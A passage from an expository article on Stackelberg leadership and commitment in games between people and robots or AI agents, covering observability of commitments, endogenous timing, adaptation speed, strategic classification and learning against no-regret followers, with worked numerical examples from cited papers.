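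The slope doesn't determine who gains when the leader has private information. In *First Mover Disadvantages with Private Information* (Gal-Or, 1987), firms choose quantities and are uncertain about demand. The leader's output reveals what it knows, so the leader produces less to suggest that demand is low. The follower can still work out the leader's information, unless that information is infinitely noisy. Over a wide range of parameter values, the follower is better off than the leader. Revealing information can therefore be a reason for the informed partner not to lead when interests conflict, whereas it was a reason to lead when a person and a robot wanted to reach the same target.

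### The follower rarely ends up in the middle

One might expect the follower to get less than the leader but more than in simultaneous play, as a kind of compromise. In a class of symmetric games this doesn't happen. von Stengel (2010), in *Follower payoffs in symmetric duopoly games*, shows that the follower gets either more than the leader or less than in simultaneous play, under three conditions:

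- The game is symmetric, so swapping the players changes nothing.
- It has a unique symmetric Nash equilibrium.
- The payoff of a player who always gives the best response either only rises or only falls as the other's action increases.

When each player's payoff rises with the other's action, as it does with prices, a leader that commits to less than the Nash level leaves the follower worse off than in simultaneous play, because the follower faces a lower action. If the leader commits to more than the Nash level, the follower chooses a lower action than the leader's, because the best response equals the other's action only at the symmetric equilibrium. The follower then faces a higher action than the leader does and responds optimally, so it gets more than the leader. If payoffs fall with the other's action, the directions are reversed.

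All four games in the table meet the conditions, and in none of them is the follower's payoff in the middle. In Game B it is, because the follower gets 1, which is between 0.75 and 3. Game B is symmetric if each player's options are "my way" and "your way", but it fails the third condition because the payoff to a person who replies optimally first falls from 3 to 0.75 and then rises to 1 as the robot becomes more likely to insist on its own way.

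In the 2003 version of the paper, von Stengel points out that when a game meets the conditions, either both players want to lead or both want to follow, which is awkward if they have to settle who goes first.

### How a larger total can leave the follower with less

The follower can lose even when the total rises, contrary to what the table might suggest. In the Up/Down game, compared with simultaneous play, the even mixture raises the total from 3 to 4 but lowers the follower's payoff from 1 to 0.5, a loss that would not appear in a team score.

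Who leads can matter much more for the division than for the total. In the price model of van Damme and Hurkens, one firm has lower costs than the other. Both still prefer following to leading and leading to simultaneous play, and total profit is higher when the low-cost firm leads. Their formulas make it possible to see how much higher. Suppose each firm sells `1 − p_i + 0.5p_j`, and the costs per unit are 0.1 and 0.5:

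| | Low-cost firm's profit | High-cost firm's profit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous play | 0.472 | 0.200 | 0.671 |
| Low-cost firm leads | 0.474 | 0.211 | 0.684 |
| High-cost firm leads | 0.483 | 0.200 | 0.683 |

Having a leader raises the total by about 2%, and choosing the better leader adds only about 0.2%. But the high-cost firm earns about 5% more as the follower than as the leader.

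The total also depends on who is counted. In the quantity game, leadership lowers the firms' combined profit from 32 to 27, but their customers get more of the product at a lower price. In the price game, the firms gain and the customers pay more. A robot and its human partner may likewise affect people outside the game, such as other drivers or a customer waiting for the finished job.

If the partners can pay each other, they can in principle choose the outcome with the largest total payoff and then divide that total. *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2024) studies leaders who commit to both a strategy and payments that depend on the outcome. In Game B, if payoffs were in money, the robot could commit to its own way and to paying the person 1 for going along, and each would get 2. But the robot has no selfish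 reason to offer the payment, because the person goes along without it.

Payments can make the follower worse off when the leader is selfish. Suppose the leader in the quantity game can pay the follower to make nothing. The more the leader produces, the less the follower could earn by competing, so the less the leader has to offer. The leader does best by making 7.2 units. The follower could then earn 5.76 by competing, so the leader pays it that much (or a fraction more) to stay out. The leader keeps 28.8, compared with 18 without payments. The firms' combined income rises from 27 to 34.56, while the follower's income falls from 9 to 5.76.

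### What an agent would need to know to lead in the follower's interest

An agent that leads for its own benefit has to predict the person's responses, but it doesn't have to know how good the result is for the person. An agent that leads in the person's interest needs to know both:

```
leading for itself:      choose the a that maximises u_L(a, b*(a))
leading for the person:  choose the a that maximises u_F(a, b*(a))
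```

Watching how the person responds may never supply the missing knowledge, because any like or dislike that depends only on the leader's action has no effect on the follower's best response. Suppose that in the Up/Down game the follower dislikes Down for reasons of their own, and gets 5 less whenever the leader plays it. Their payoffs against Down are then −5 for Left and −4 for Right, instead of 0 and 1. The follower still responds to every mixture as before, so the leader would calculate the same commitments. But a commitment to Down now leaves the follower at −4 instead of 1.

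A person who adapts smoothly to a robot may therefore be unhappy with what the robot is doing. To find out whether people are happy with it, designers could ask them or let them choose between a robot that plays Up and one that plays Down.

They also have to decide how much the person's payoff should count against the robot's own. This can't be worked out from the person's responses either, because multiplying all the person's payoffs by 10 leaves every best response the same but can change which outcome has the largest total. Some designs for automated cars add the other driver's inconvenience to the leader's objective with a chosen weight, and the effect of such a weight varies a lot between games. In the original Up/Down game, a leader that counts the follower's payoff at half the value of its own still chooses the even mixture, because it gains one unit for each unit the follower loses.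 It commits to Down only if the weight is above 1. In the quantity game, a weight of one half is enough to bring the leader back to producing 4 units, and both firms then earn 16. With a weight of 1, the leader produces and earns nothing, while the follower earns 36, which is the largest possible total for the two firms.

A designer could instead require that the person get at least as much as in simultaneous play. In the Up/Down game, this rules out the mixture and leaves the commitment to Down, with payoffs of (3, 1). Applying the requirement means predicting what would happen without a leader, which is uncertain when there are several equilibria. In Game B, the person could have got 0.75, 1 or 3 in simultaneous play, and the robot's preferred outcome meets the requirement if the prediction is 0.75 or 1, but not if it is 3.

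People who are asked about their payoffs may have reason to exaggerate. Suppose the follower in the original Up/Down game tells a selfish leader that matching on Up is worth 9 to them rather than 1. The leader concludes that the follower will play Right only if the leader plays Up at most 10% of the time, so it commits to playing Up 10% of the time. The follower's true payoff rises from 0.5 to 0.9. If the agent maximises only the person's payoff, the person has no reason to lie, since an honest report already gets them the best outcome available. An agent that maximises the two partners' total payoff is easier to exploit. In Game B, the two ways of doing the task have the same total, so a person who slightly overstates how much they prefer their own way will get it every time.

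## Theory of when a commitment is believed and which partner ends up leading

A leader gains nothing from a commitment that the follower doesn't see or doesn't believe. The economist Thomas Schelling made this point in 1960, and *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (Huck and Müller, 1998) reduces it to two conditions. The leader must be unable to take the commitment back and must be able to communicate it reliably. Both conditions are hard to guarantee between a person and a machine, because a person may misread which way a robot is turning, and a software company can change a policy overnight.

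### When the follower may misread the leader

In *Commitment and observability in games*, Bagwell (1995) modelled a leader who moves first and can't change the move, and a follower who sees only a signal of it, which is occasionally wrong. If the follower has a single best response to each of the leader's actions, the equilibria in which neither player randomises are exactly those of simultaneous play, however rare the errors are.

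In the Up/Down game, the leader gets 2 in simultaneous play and 3 by committing to Down. Suppose the follower sees a signal of the leader's move that is wrong 1% of the time. If the follower is certain that the leader plays Down, it treats an "up" signal as an error and plays Right anyway. The leader can foresee this and switch to Up to get 4 instead of 3, so the follower's certainty is mistaken. If the follower is instead certain of Up, it plays Left whatever the signal, and the leader's best reply to Left is Up. The follower can therefore be correctly certain only of Up, and the leader gets 2, as in simultaneous play.

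In *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (1997), van Damme and Hurkens reply that this conclusion depends on ignoring equilibria in which players randomise. Huck and Müller give formulas for all the equilibria of a game with the same incentives as Up/Down. With a 1% error rate there are three:

| Leader plays Down | Follower plays Right after "down" | Follower plays Right after "up" | Leader's average payoff |
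|---|---|---|---|
| Never | Never | Never | 2.00 |
| 1% of the time | 51% | Never | 2.01 |
| 99% of the time | Always | 49% | 2.99 |

In the last row, the leader plays Up just often enough that an "up" signal is equally likely to be a real Up or a misread Down. That signal therefore leaves the follower indifferent, and it responds by playing Left about half the time, which is enough to stop the leader from preferring Up. As the errors become rarer, this equilibrium approaches the Stackelberg outcome.

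Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, computed the equilibria of Bagwell's own example, whose incentives also match Up/Down, and found that one with a high probability of commitment exists only if the signal is right at least three quarters of the time. Playing Down lowers the leader's payoff by 1, while a reply of Right gives the leader 2 more than a reply of Left. Down is therefore worthwhile only if it raises the chance of Right by at least 50 percentage points. At 75% accuracy, a follower who always trusts the signal raises it by exactly that much, from 25% to 75%.

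Bagwell's argument also requires a follower who is certain in advance of the leader's move. Suppose the follower initially thinks there is a 5% chance of Up. With a 1% error rate, an "up" signal is then about five times as likely to be genuine as mistaken, so the follower responds to it with Left. Knowing this, the leader expects 2.98 from Down and 2.02 from Up, and commits to Down. Most people who meet an unfamiliar robot probably have at least this much doubt, which makes Bagwell's result less worrying in practice. In Huck and Müller's laboratory test, play also moved close to the Stackelberg outcome.

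Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996) study games with several leaders and followers in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*. They show that small errors in observing the leaders' commitments leave at least one of the error-free sequential outcomes approximately unchanged, unless the payoffs contain exact coincidences.

Observing the leader can also take effort. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games, including markets where firms choose quantities or prices, needing even a little effort to observe the leader results in the same equilibrium payoffs as if nobody could. The follower won't make that effort if they already know what the leader will do, and the leader has no reason to keep a commitment that nobody observes.

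The Up/Down game has an equilibrium that avoids this. If looking reduces the follower's payoff by 0.01, the leader can play Down 99% of the time while the follower looks half the time and otherwise plays Right without looking. The leader averages 3 from either action, and the follower averages 0.99 with or without looking. Looking half the time is enough to preserve the leader's advantage in this game. Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, finds a mixed equilibrium that fully preserves the value of commitment in contests where the follower chooses how precisely to observe.

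### Why matching games are less exposed

In Game A, if the follower is sure the leader chose A and ignores contrary signals, the leader has no reason to switch to B, because switching would only cause a mismatch. The better match therefore survives any amount of noise, and the robot's way also does in Game B when the robot leads. Noise threatens commitments that the leader would like to abandon once the follower has replied, such as Down or the 6 units in the quantity game.

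Noise does weaken the leader in Game A in another way. With perfect observation, a leader who commits to A rules out the worse match, B. With noise, a pair can stay at B, because a follower who is certain that the leader will choose B dismisses a signal of A as an error. But the follower has to be nearly certain. If the signal is wrong 1% of the time, a follower who thought A more than about 0.75% likely will switch to A after one signal of it. If the signal is wrong 10% of the time, the threshold is nearly 8%.

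### What makes an agent's policy a commitment

Economists developed these models for firms, so applying them to software takes some extrapolation. An agent's policy is a commitment if it will stay the same whatever the person does. The clearest case is an agent whose parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, no longer change. However, the agent may still yield to the person under a frozen policy. A robot that always adopts the person's goal after two refusals is fully committed to its rule, and a person who knows the rule can lead the robot. A language model with frozen parameters likewise changes its answers depending on what the user types.

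An agent that its developers retrain periodically is committed between updates, but a person may be able to influence the next update. Suppose a person and a robot play Game B for 30 rounds, and the developers retrain the robot after the first 10. If they use only this person's data, and consistent refusal would make the robot switch to the person's way, the person loses 10 in payoff by refusing before the update and gains 40 after it. If they pool data from a million users, the person still loses 10 by refusing but changes almost nothing. The same retraining schedule may therefore commit the agent towards each of many customers, but not towards the only worker who uses a particular machine.

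Published rules usually restrict an agent's actions without fully fixing them. Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier, in *The Limits of Commitment*, study a leader who can commit only to a set of actions. In the quantity game, a rule against making fewer than 6 units gives the leader the full Stackelberg profit of 18. Once the follower has chosen 3, the leader would like to cut back to 4.5, but the rule prevents it. A rule against making more than 6 units has no effect, because the two firms then make 4 each, as in simultaneous play.

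When the sets of actions a leader can commit to are ranges that don't overlap, its payoff lies between its simultaneous and Stackelberg payoffs. Other menus of partial commitments can leave it with less than its worst payoff from simultaneous play, so publishing some of an agent's rules can be worse for the agent than publishing none.

Programs that can read each other's code can make commitments that depend on what the other program is committed to. DiGiovanni and Clifton's *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* cites earlier work showing that such commitments can resolve failures of cooperation when both sides have complete information. A person has no code for an agent to read and usually can't verify the agent's code, so the person has to rely more on the agent's record.

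Reputation can make up for the lack of a binding commitment. Suppose the follower in the Up/Down game plays Right until the leader plays Up, and plays Left forever afterwards. By playing Up, the leader gains 1 immediately but loses 1 in every later round, so it has reason to keep playing Down if the chance of another round is always at least one half. But with a 1% error rate, the follower would switch to Left after 100 rounds on average, even if the leader were completely faithful.

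### What a person can learn from a limited number of rounds

Ten identical moves in a row do not establish that a robot will always make the same move. A robot that turns the table the other way a quarter of the time would still produce such a run about 6% of the time. Even after 100 identical moves, a 3% rate of exceptions remains plausible.

Random mixtures are much harder to recognise. In security games, a defender commits to a random schedule. Conitzer (2016), in *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment*, gives the usual justification, which is that the attacker can watch repeatedly and learn the probabilities before acting. Conitzer adds that Nash equilibrium would arguably be the more natural prediction if the attacker couldn't observe the defender's actions.

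In the Up/Down game, the follower should play Right if the leader plays Up less than half the time. The last column below shows roughly how many rounds the follower must watch before the observed share of Up typically falls two standard errors below one half, a common threshold for ruling out chance. The payoffs apply once the follower plays Right.

| Leader plays Up | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff | Rounds to watch |
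|---|---|---|---|
| 49% | 3.49 | 0.51 | 10,000 |
| 40% | 3.40 | 0.60 | 100 |
| 30% | 3.30 | 0.70 | 25 |
| Never | 3.00 | 1.00 | 4 |

The commitment that is best in theory is almost impossible for a person to detect. If a leader will meet each person only a few dozen times, a mixture further from one half would probably be better for both.

A person who never refuses a robot also can't learn whether it would always insist on its own way or give way after a single refusal. In Game B, a refusal lowers the person's payoff by 1. If ten more rounds remain and the robot would give way in all of them, the person gains 20. Refusing once is therefore worthwhile if the person thinks it has more than a 5% chance of working. In a long collaboration, people have reason to test a robot's commitment even if they believe it is probably genuine.

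### When either partner could go first

*Endogenous Stackelberg Leadership* (van Damme and Hurkens, 1996) analyses the case where both partners can make believable commitments, using a timing game that Hamilton and Slutsky proposed in 1990. Each of two firms chooses its quantity on only one of two dates. Firms that choose on the same date do so simultaneously, while a firm that waits sees what the other did on the first date.

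The game has three pure-strategy equilibria. In two of them, one firm commits early and the other waits. In the third, both commit early to the quantities they would choose if they moved simultaneously. The third is implausible because waiting is never worse for a firm than committing to that quantity, and is sometimes better. This leaves the two equilibria with a leader, and each firm prefers the one in which it leads.

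To choose between them, van Damme and Hurkens use risk dominance, a concept from John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten. The idea is that players who don't know which of two equilibria to expect will settle on the less risky one. If each firm can only commit to its leader quantity or wait, this comes down to how large a risk of a clash each can tolerate:

```
gain = payoff from leading − payoff if both wait
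loss = payoff from following − payoff if both commit
commit if the chance that the other commits < gain / (gain + loss)
```

The firm with the higher threshold leads. Suppose that in the quantity game one firm produces for free and the other pays 1 per unit. The formulas in the paper then give these profits:

| | Low-cost firm | High-cost firm |
|---|---|---|
| It leads | 21.13 | 12.50 |
| Both wait | 18.78 | 11.11 |
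| It follows | 12.25 | 5.06 |
| Both commit | 3.25 | −2.50 |
| Threshold | 21% | 16% |

The low-cost firm can tolerate a higher chance of a clash, so it leads. Van Damme and Hurkens prove that the result still holds when firms may commit to any quantity. They warn that the simple comparison can mislead in other games. When firms set prices instead, it implies that the high-cost firm leads, while the full analysis shows that the low-cost firm leads again.

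Stackelberg had suggested that the firm that loses less in a clash would become the leader. His criterion gives a different answer from the calculation above when one firm has large fixed costs. Those costs increase the firm's losses in a clash, but they cancel out of the gain and the loss in the calculation because the firm pays them in every outcome.

The prediction that the low-cost firm leads depends on the number of early dates on which the firms can commit. If another early date is added before the existing one and neither firm commits on it, the original game remains and the low-cost firm will lead. The low-cost firm therefore has no reason to hurry, and the high-cost firm can commit on the first date without fearing a clash. Each further date reverses the roles again. Van Damme and Hurkens conclude that a model with three or more separate dates doesn't represent commitment well.

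### Games A and B with an early and a late date

In Game A, the partners have no reason to compete for the lead, but letting them choose when to commit doesn't guarantee the better match. Suppose each partner expects the other to commit early to B, and expects the mixed equilibrium, worth about 1.71, if both wait. Committing to B then yields 3 whether the other commits to B or waits. Waiting yields 3 if the other commits to B but only about 1.71 if the other also waits, and committing to A yields 0 if the other commits to B.

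van Damme and Hurkens (1993), in *Commitment robust equilibria and endogenous timing*, show for a game of this kind that the inferior match passes several standard tests of whether an equilibrium is sensible. It fails if the partners are sure they would match on B later anyway, because committing to B early then only adds a risk of mismatch. Either partner can then safely commit to A.

In Game B, let each partner either commit early to its own way or wait, and suppose that they play the mixed equilibrium if both wait. The robot's payoff comes first:

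| | Person commits | Person waits |
|---|---|---|
| Robot commits | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |
| Robot waits | 1, 3 | 0.75, 0.75 |

Each partner gains 2.25 by leading instead of waiting when the other waits, and loses 1 by committing when the other commits. Each therefore does better by committing if the other commits less than 69% of the time. Because this threshold is the same for both, risk dominance doesn't determine which one leads. If they randomise, each commits 69% of the time, they clash in nearly half of their attempts, and each averages 0.92. Letting them also commit early to the other's way raises this average only to 0.975. Each would do better by agreeing to follow and getting 1 for certain.

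The tie breaks when a mismatch hurts one partner more than the other. Suppose that every mismatch gives the person a payoff of −2 instead of 0, perhaps because the table strains their back, while the robot still gets 0. The person's mixed-equilibrium payoff falls to −0.125 and their threshold to 51%. The robot's threshold stays at 69%, so the robot leads. The partner that loses more from a mismatch ends up following, which seems an unfair way to assign the roles.

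But the robot's designers choose its payoff for a mismatch. If they set it to −5, the robot's threshold falls to 43% and the person leads. A designer who leaves deadlock out of the robot's objective, perhaps because waiting doesn't harm the machine, may therefore make the robot the leader without intending to.

Other models that van Damme and Hurkens review suggest more features that could determine which firm leads. A firm may lead if it is much better informed than its rival, or if it is indifferent to risk and its rival is cautious. When one large firm faces many small ones under uncertain demand, the large firm commits and the small ones stay flexible, because none of them can affect the market alone. By analogy, an agent that serves thousands of people with one policy is more likely to lead than a robot that works with a single colleague.

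Often, though, the company that makes an agent commits first, because it fixes much of the agent's policy before the user meets it. The user can lead only if the company has built an agent that waits for the user to commit, or if the user can commit even earlier, for example by refusing to buy a robot that won't take instructions.

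## Theory of how speed of adaptation decides who leads

Partners who work together for a long time might not commit to anything in advance. Each keeps revising what they do as results come in, and software can revise far more often than a person can. If one partner adapts much faster than the other, the pair can still reach a Stackelberg equilibrium, with the slower partner as leader.

### The slower partner faces the leader's problem

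Suppose a person sets one dial to `h` and a machine sets another to `m`. Their costs are

```
machine's cost:  (m − h)²/2
person's cost:   (h − 1)²/2 + m²/2
```

The machine's best response is to copy the person, `m = h`. The person wants their own dial at 1 and the machine's at 0. If the person treats `m` as fixed, `h = 1` is their best choice for any value of `m`, so the Nash equilibrium is `h = m = 1`. At that point, the person's loss is 0.5 and the machine's is 0.

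If the machine instead revises its dial a thousand times between the person's revisions, it has settled on `m = h` by the time the person looks at the result. The person's cost for a setting of `h` is therefore `(h − 1)²/2 + h²/2`, which is lowest at `h = 0.5`. At that setting, the person's cost is 0.25, half as much as before, and the machine's cost is still 0.

Writing `C` for the person's cost and `m*` for the machine's best response, the conditions for the person's best setting are

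```
machine's dial treated as fixed:  ∂C/∂h = 0
machine reacts fully:             ∂C/∂h + (slope of m*) × ∂C/∂m = 0
```

The extra term is the effect of the machine's reaction on the person. In the example, the second condition is `(h − 1) + 1 × m = 0`, which gives `h = 0.5` when `m = h`. The same term determined what a leading firm gained in the two markets.

If the person adapts faster, the machine faces the leader's problem, but it cannot influence the person's action. The person's best response is 1 whatever the machine does, so the slope of that response is zero and the pair ends up at the Nash equilibrium.

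A person who adapts more slowly than the machine has an opportunity to lead, but they can miss it. Someone who assumes that the machine's dial will stay put sets `h = 1` and has a cost of 0.5, however fast the machine is. To lead, they have to realise that the machine copies them, or try several settings and compare the costs after the machine has settled. Chasnov and colleagues' laboratory game tested whether people do this, using machines that adapted at different rates.

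The difference in speed doesn't have to be very large. Suppose that between the person's revisions, the machine closes a fraction `k` of the gap to its best response, and that the person judges each small change by the cost just before the next revision. The person then stops adjusting when `(h − 1) + k × m = 0`, which gives `h = 1/(1 + k)`.

| Share of the gap the machine closes | Person's setting | Person's cost |
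|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.500 |
| 25% | 0.80 | 0.340 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 0.278 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 0.251 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.250 |

A machine that closes half the gap gives the person most of the gain. A person could get the full gain from a slow machine by waiting longer before judging whether each change was worthwhile. The gain therefore depends on how far the machine has adapted by the time the person makes that judgment.

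The player that adapts faster becomes the follower, and whether that is an advantage depends on the payoffs. In the price game, following was the better role, so a firm in that market would want to adapt faster than its rival.

### A decision-maker that can choose its speed

*Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) applies this reasoning to decision rules that people try to game. For example, a bank lends according to credit scores, and applicants open extra credit cards to raise theirs. In earlier models, the bank leads because it announces a rule and the applicants adapt to it. Zrnic and colleagues point out that this assumes the applicants adapt much faster than the bank revises its rule.

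A proactive decision-maker updates more slowly than the people it judges, and a reactive one updates faster. A spam filter that stays the same for months is proactive, and spammers do best to write whatever gets past it. If the filter retrains every couple of hours and the spammers change their emails once a week, the filter is reactive. The spammers then have to judge an email by how well it does after the filter has adjusted to it, much as some drivers anticipate how a pricing algorithm will react to them.

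Zrnic and colleagues prove that repeated play can converge to an outcome with either side as the leader. A proactive decision-maker doesn't know how people will respond, so it deploys a slightly altered rule, waits for them to adapt, measures its loss and adjusts the rule accordingly. If that loss is a convex function of the rule (bowl-shaped, with no false minimum) and some smoothness conditions hold, the decision-maker's average loss approaches what it would get as the Stackelberg leader. The guaranteed rate is slow, since the bound on the average excess loss shrinks with the fourth root of the number of updates, so halving the bound takes sixteen times as many updates.

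If the decision-maker is reactive, both sides' average losses approach those of the equilibrium in which the agents (the spammers or applicants) lead. For this to happen, the decision-maker must get close to its best response between the agents' updates, and the agents must learn from the losses they incur after it has reacted. The main results assume that the faster side can make unlimited updates between the slower side's updates. A fixed number can be enough when the decision-maker is proactive and the agents steadily move in whichever direction lowers their own loss.

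Both sides can prefer the agents to lead. Zrnic and colleagues show this first for a bank that predicts an outcome by linear regression, where the prediction is a weight times some feature of the applicant. Suppose the correct weight is 1 and each applicant can shift their feature by up to 2 units without changing the true outcome. The formulas in the paper then give:

| | Applicants' shift | Bank's weight | Rise in predicted outcome | Bank's loss from gaming |
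|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank leads | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| Applicants lead | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

When the bank leads, the applicants shift as far as they can, and the bank protects itself by nearly ignoring the feature. The applicants shift less when they lead, because they foresee that shifting further would make the bank trust the feature less.

This example depends on the odd restriction that the bank's formula has no constant term. All the applicants shift by the same amount, so with a constant term the bank could subtract the shift, and each side would do equally well under either order.

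This objection applies less to the classification example, because only agents whose true label is negative change their features. They all make the same shift, up to a maximum size, and the true labels stay fixed. The decision-maker uses logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the probability that a case is positive. Zrnic and colleagues prove that neither side does worse when the agents lead.

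Leading can't hurt the agents, because they can always make the shift they would have made as followers, and the decision-maker's best response to that shift is the rule it would have chosen as leader. The decision-maker does at least as well by following as by leading. When it leads, the agents respond to its rule with the shift that harms the decision-maker most. When it follows, the shift is no more harmful to any given rule, and the decision-maker can choose its rule afterwards.

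The proof doesn't show that either side does strictly better when the agents lead. In simulations with a maximum shift of 2, both sides did better with the agents leading when 10% or 50% of the cases were positive, but the order made no difference when 90% were. With a maximum shift of 1, the order made no difference for any share of positive cases. Both sides therefore prefer the agents to lead in some settings and are indifferent in others.

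Zrnic and colleagues also treat the agents as one player with a collective action, but a crowd of separate agents can adapt more slowly than an algorithm and still be unable to lead it. A single applicant has no reason to hold back, because one applicant can't affect how the bank retrains its model. The same is true of one user among a million whose data developers pool. If every applicant reasons this way in the linear example, they all shift by 2 and the bank sets its weight to 0.2, exactly as if the bank had led.

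People may also choose their own speed. Zrnic and colleagues note that if both sides want to lead, each has a reason to slow down, and the interaction might never start.

### When both partners are still learning what they want

A person who uses a chatbot moves first in every exchange by writing a request. *Impact of Decentralized Learning on Player Utilities in Stackelberg Games* (Donahue, Immorlica and colleagues, 2024) models the person as the leader and the chatbot as the follower. Their payoffs can differ because the chatbot's training may have given it a different objective. Both learn from experience, and each sees only its own payoff, with random noise added.

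Donahue and colleagues prove that no pair of learning methods can guarantee both the person and the agent at least their payoffs from the Stackelberg equilibrium, however much they practice. Their proof uses two games that differ in a single number. The labels here are invented, the person's payoff comes first, and `δ` is a very small positive number.

| Person's request | Plain answer | Elaborate answer |
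|---|---|---|
| Brief | 0.6, δ | 0.2, and either 0 or 2δ |
| Detailed | 0.5, 0.6 | 0.4, 0.4 |

If the chatbot gets 0 from giving an elaborate answer to a brief request, its best response to either request is a plain answer. The person then makes brief requests, and the equilibrium payoffs are 0.6 for the person and `δ` for the chatbot. If the chatbot instead gets `2δ` from that elaborate answer, its best response to a brief request is to give it, which is worth only 0.2 to the person. The person then makes detailed requests, and the payoffs are 0.5 for the person and 0.6 for the chatbot.

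The partners may be unable to find out which game they are in. Suppose `δ` is 0.002, the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and they interact 10,000 times. Even if they spent every round testing elaborate answers to brief requests, their estimate of the chatbot's payoff would have a standard error of 0.01, more than twice the 0.004 difference they are looking for.

If the person and the chatbot can't tell the two games apart, they behave the same way in both. In the first game, every detailed request leaves the person at least 0.1 short of the equilibrium payoff. In the second, every brief request leaves the chatbot about 0.6 short. The best compromise is to make one request in seven brief, and even then one of them falls short by about 0.086 per round on average. A player's total shortfall, which Donahue and colleagues call its regret, is linear here. It grows in proportion to the number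 of rounds, so practice never reduces the average. A central planner who controlled both partners and saw both payoffs would do no better.

The difficulty comes from near-ties, as it did for the automated inspector. The chatbot's payoff is almost the same whichever answer it gives to a brief request, but the choice matters a lot to the person.

Donahue and colleagues therefore propose a benchmark that tolerates small errors. For the leader, it assumes that the follower may choose any reply within `ε` of its best, and that it picks the one that is worst for the leader. The benchmark is the most that the leader can secure under this assumption, plus `ε`. For the follower, it likewise assumes the worst among the actions that might be nearly best for the leader. In both cases, they use whichever `ε`, up to a chosen maximum, gives the lowest value. In slides on the same work, Jagadeesan, Donahue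 and colleagues (2024) give the values for the two games:

| Chatbot's payoff from an elaborate answer to a brief request | Stackelberg payoffs | Error-tolerant benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6, δ | 0.5 + δ, δ |
| 2δ | 0.5, 0.6 | 0.5, 3δ |

In the second game, the follower's benchmark falls from 0.6 to almost zero, so a follower can have no regret by this standard and still be badly off. This matters most when the follower is a person, as in Donahue and colleagues' other example, where a recommender system offers a selection and the user picks from it.

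Donahue and colleagues find learning methods whose regret against this benchmark grows roughly as `T^(2/3)` over `T` rounds. The average shortfall per round shrinks as `T^(−1/3)`, so halving it takes eight times as many rounds. A lone learner in a comparable problem can achieve regret of `T^(1/2)`, so halving the average shortfall takes only four times as many rounds. Ignoring constants, the average shortfall after 1,000 rounds is about 0.1 for the pair and 0.03 for the lone learner.

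In general, no method can keep losses over `T` rounds substantially below the order of `T^(2/3)`, because the partners sometimes have to test a combination that is bad for them. Suppose the leader loses 0.5 in each such test, and detecting a difference of size `δ` takes about `1/δ²` tests. If the difference goes undetected, one partner loses about `δ` in every round. With a million rounds and a `δ` of 0.01, the total loss is about 5,000 with the tests and about 10,000 without them. Both amounts are of the order of `T^(2/3)`, which is 10,000.

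Learning is faster when the partners agree about which outcomes differ meaningfully, even if they disagree about which is better. Donahue and colleagues measure this agreement by the largest ratio between the two players' payoff differences over all pairs of outcomes. The ratio is 1 when payoffs are identical and 3 in Game B, but at least 200 in the chatbot games if `δ` is 0.002. When the ratio is bounded, both partners can reach their original Stackelberg payoffs with regret that grows as `T^(1/2)`, up to a logarithmic factor. Most of the difficulty therefore arises when two outcomes have nearly equal payoffs for one partner but very different payoffs for the other.

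### Why a leader should learn more slowly than the follower

In the chatbot model, the order of moves makes the person the leader, but speed still affects how well the pair does. Jagadeesan and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which both players like the same outcome best. The leader's payoff comes first:

| Leader's action | Reply 1 | Reply 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.2, 0 |
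| Action 2 | 0.5, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.2 |

Suppose both players start by trying each of their options equally often and then stick with what worked best. While the follower is still trying both replies, the leader gets 0.4 on average from action 1 and 0.45 from action 2. The leader therefore settles on action 2, and the follower later settles on reply 1. This gives the leader 0.5 and the follower 0.3, although they could have had 0.6 and 0.4 if the leader had settled on action 1.

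The leader can avoid this failure by discarding what it observed while the follower was experimenting. Donahue and colleagues prove that both players then reach the `T^(2/3)` rate if the follower uses the same try-then-commit method, and a more flexible version works with many other kinds of follower. Yu and Chen (2024), in *Decentralized Online Learning in General-Sum Stackelberg Games*, find a similar failure when both players use another standard algorithm and fix it by making the leader explore longer.

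A person who tries two phrasings of a request on a new assistant and keeps the one that works better at first may choose wrongly if the assistant is still learning how to respond. They would do better to try both again later.

### What a leader can gain from a follower that learns

Many learning programs use no-regret algorithms. An algorithm is no-regret if its average regret, meaning its shortfall from the best single action in hindsight, goes to zero whatever the other player does. This gives a follower some protection, but a leader who knows the follower uses such an algorithm may still be able to exploit it.

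Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) prove in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* that a leader who knows the learner's payoffs can get arbitrarily close to its Stackelberg payoff per round against any no-regret learner. They assume that the learner has no redundant actions, meaning actions that some mixture of its other actions always matches or beats. The leader plays its best commitment, adjusted slightly so that the reply it wants is strictly best for the learner. Any other reply then gives the learner a lower payoff, so the share of rounds in which a no-regret learner chooses other replies must shrink toward zero.

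In the Up/Down game, a learner facing a leader who plays Up 49% of the time eventually plays Right almost every time. The learner has no regret, because no fixed action would have done better against this leader, but it earns only about half what it would in simultaneous play. Regret compares the follower's payoff only with other replies to the same leader, so a no-regret guarantee is weak evidence of follower welfare.

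The learner may also take very long to stop playing Left often. Suppose its total regret after `T` rounds can be as large as `√T`. Each Left adds 0.02 to its regret (it gets 0.49 instead of 0.51), so it could play Left up to `50√T` times, and the regret bound guarantees that Left makes up less than 10% of rounds only after 250,000 rounds. If the leader plays Up 40% of the time instead, each Left adds 0.2, and the same guarantee holds after 2,500 rounds.

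A leader can sometimes get more than its Stackelberg payoff. Deng and colleagues prove that this is possible in some games against mean-based algorithms, which favour whatever has the best record so far. Several standard no-regret algorithms work this way, including multiplicative weights, which shifts probability towards actions that have paid well. Here is a made-up example, with the leader's payoff first:

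| Leader's action | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2, 1.1 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Y | 2, 0 | 0, 2 | 4, 1 |

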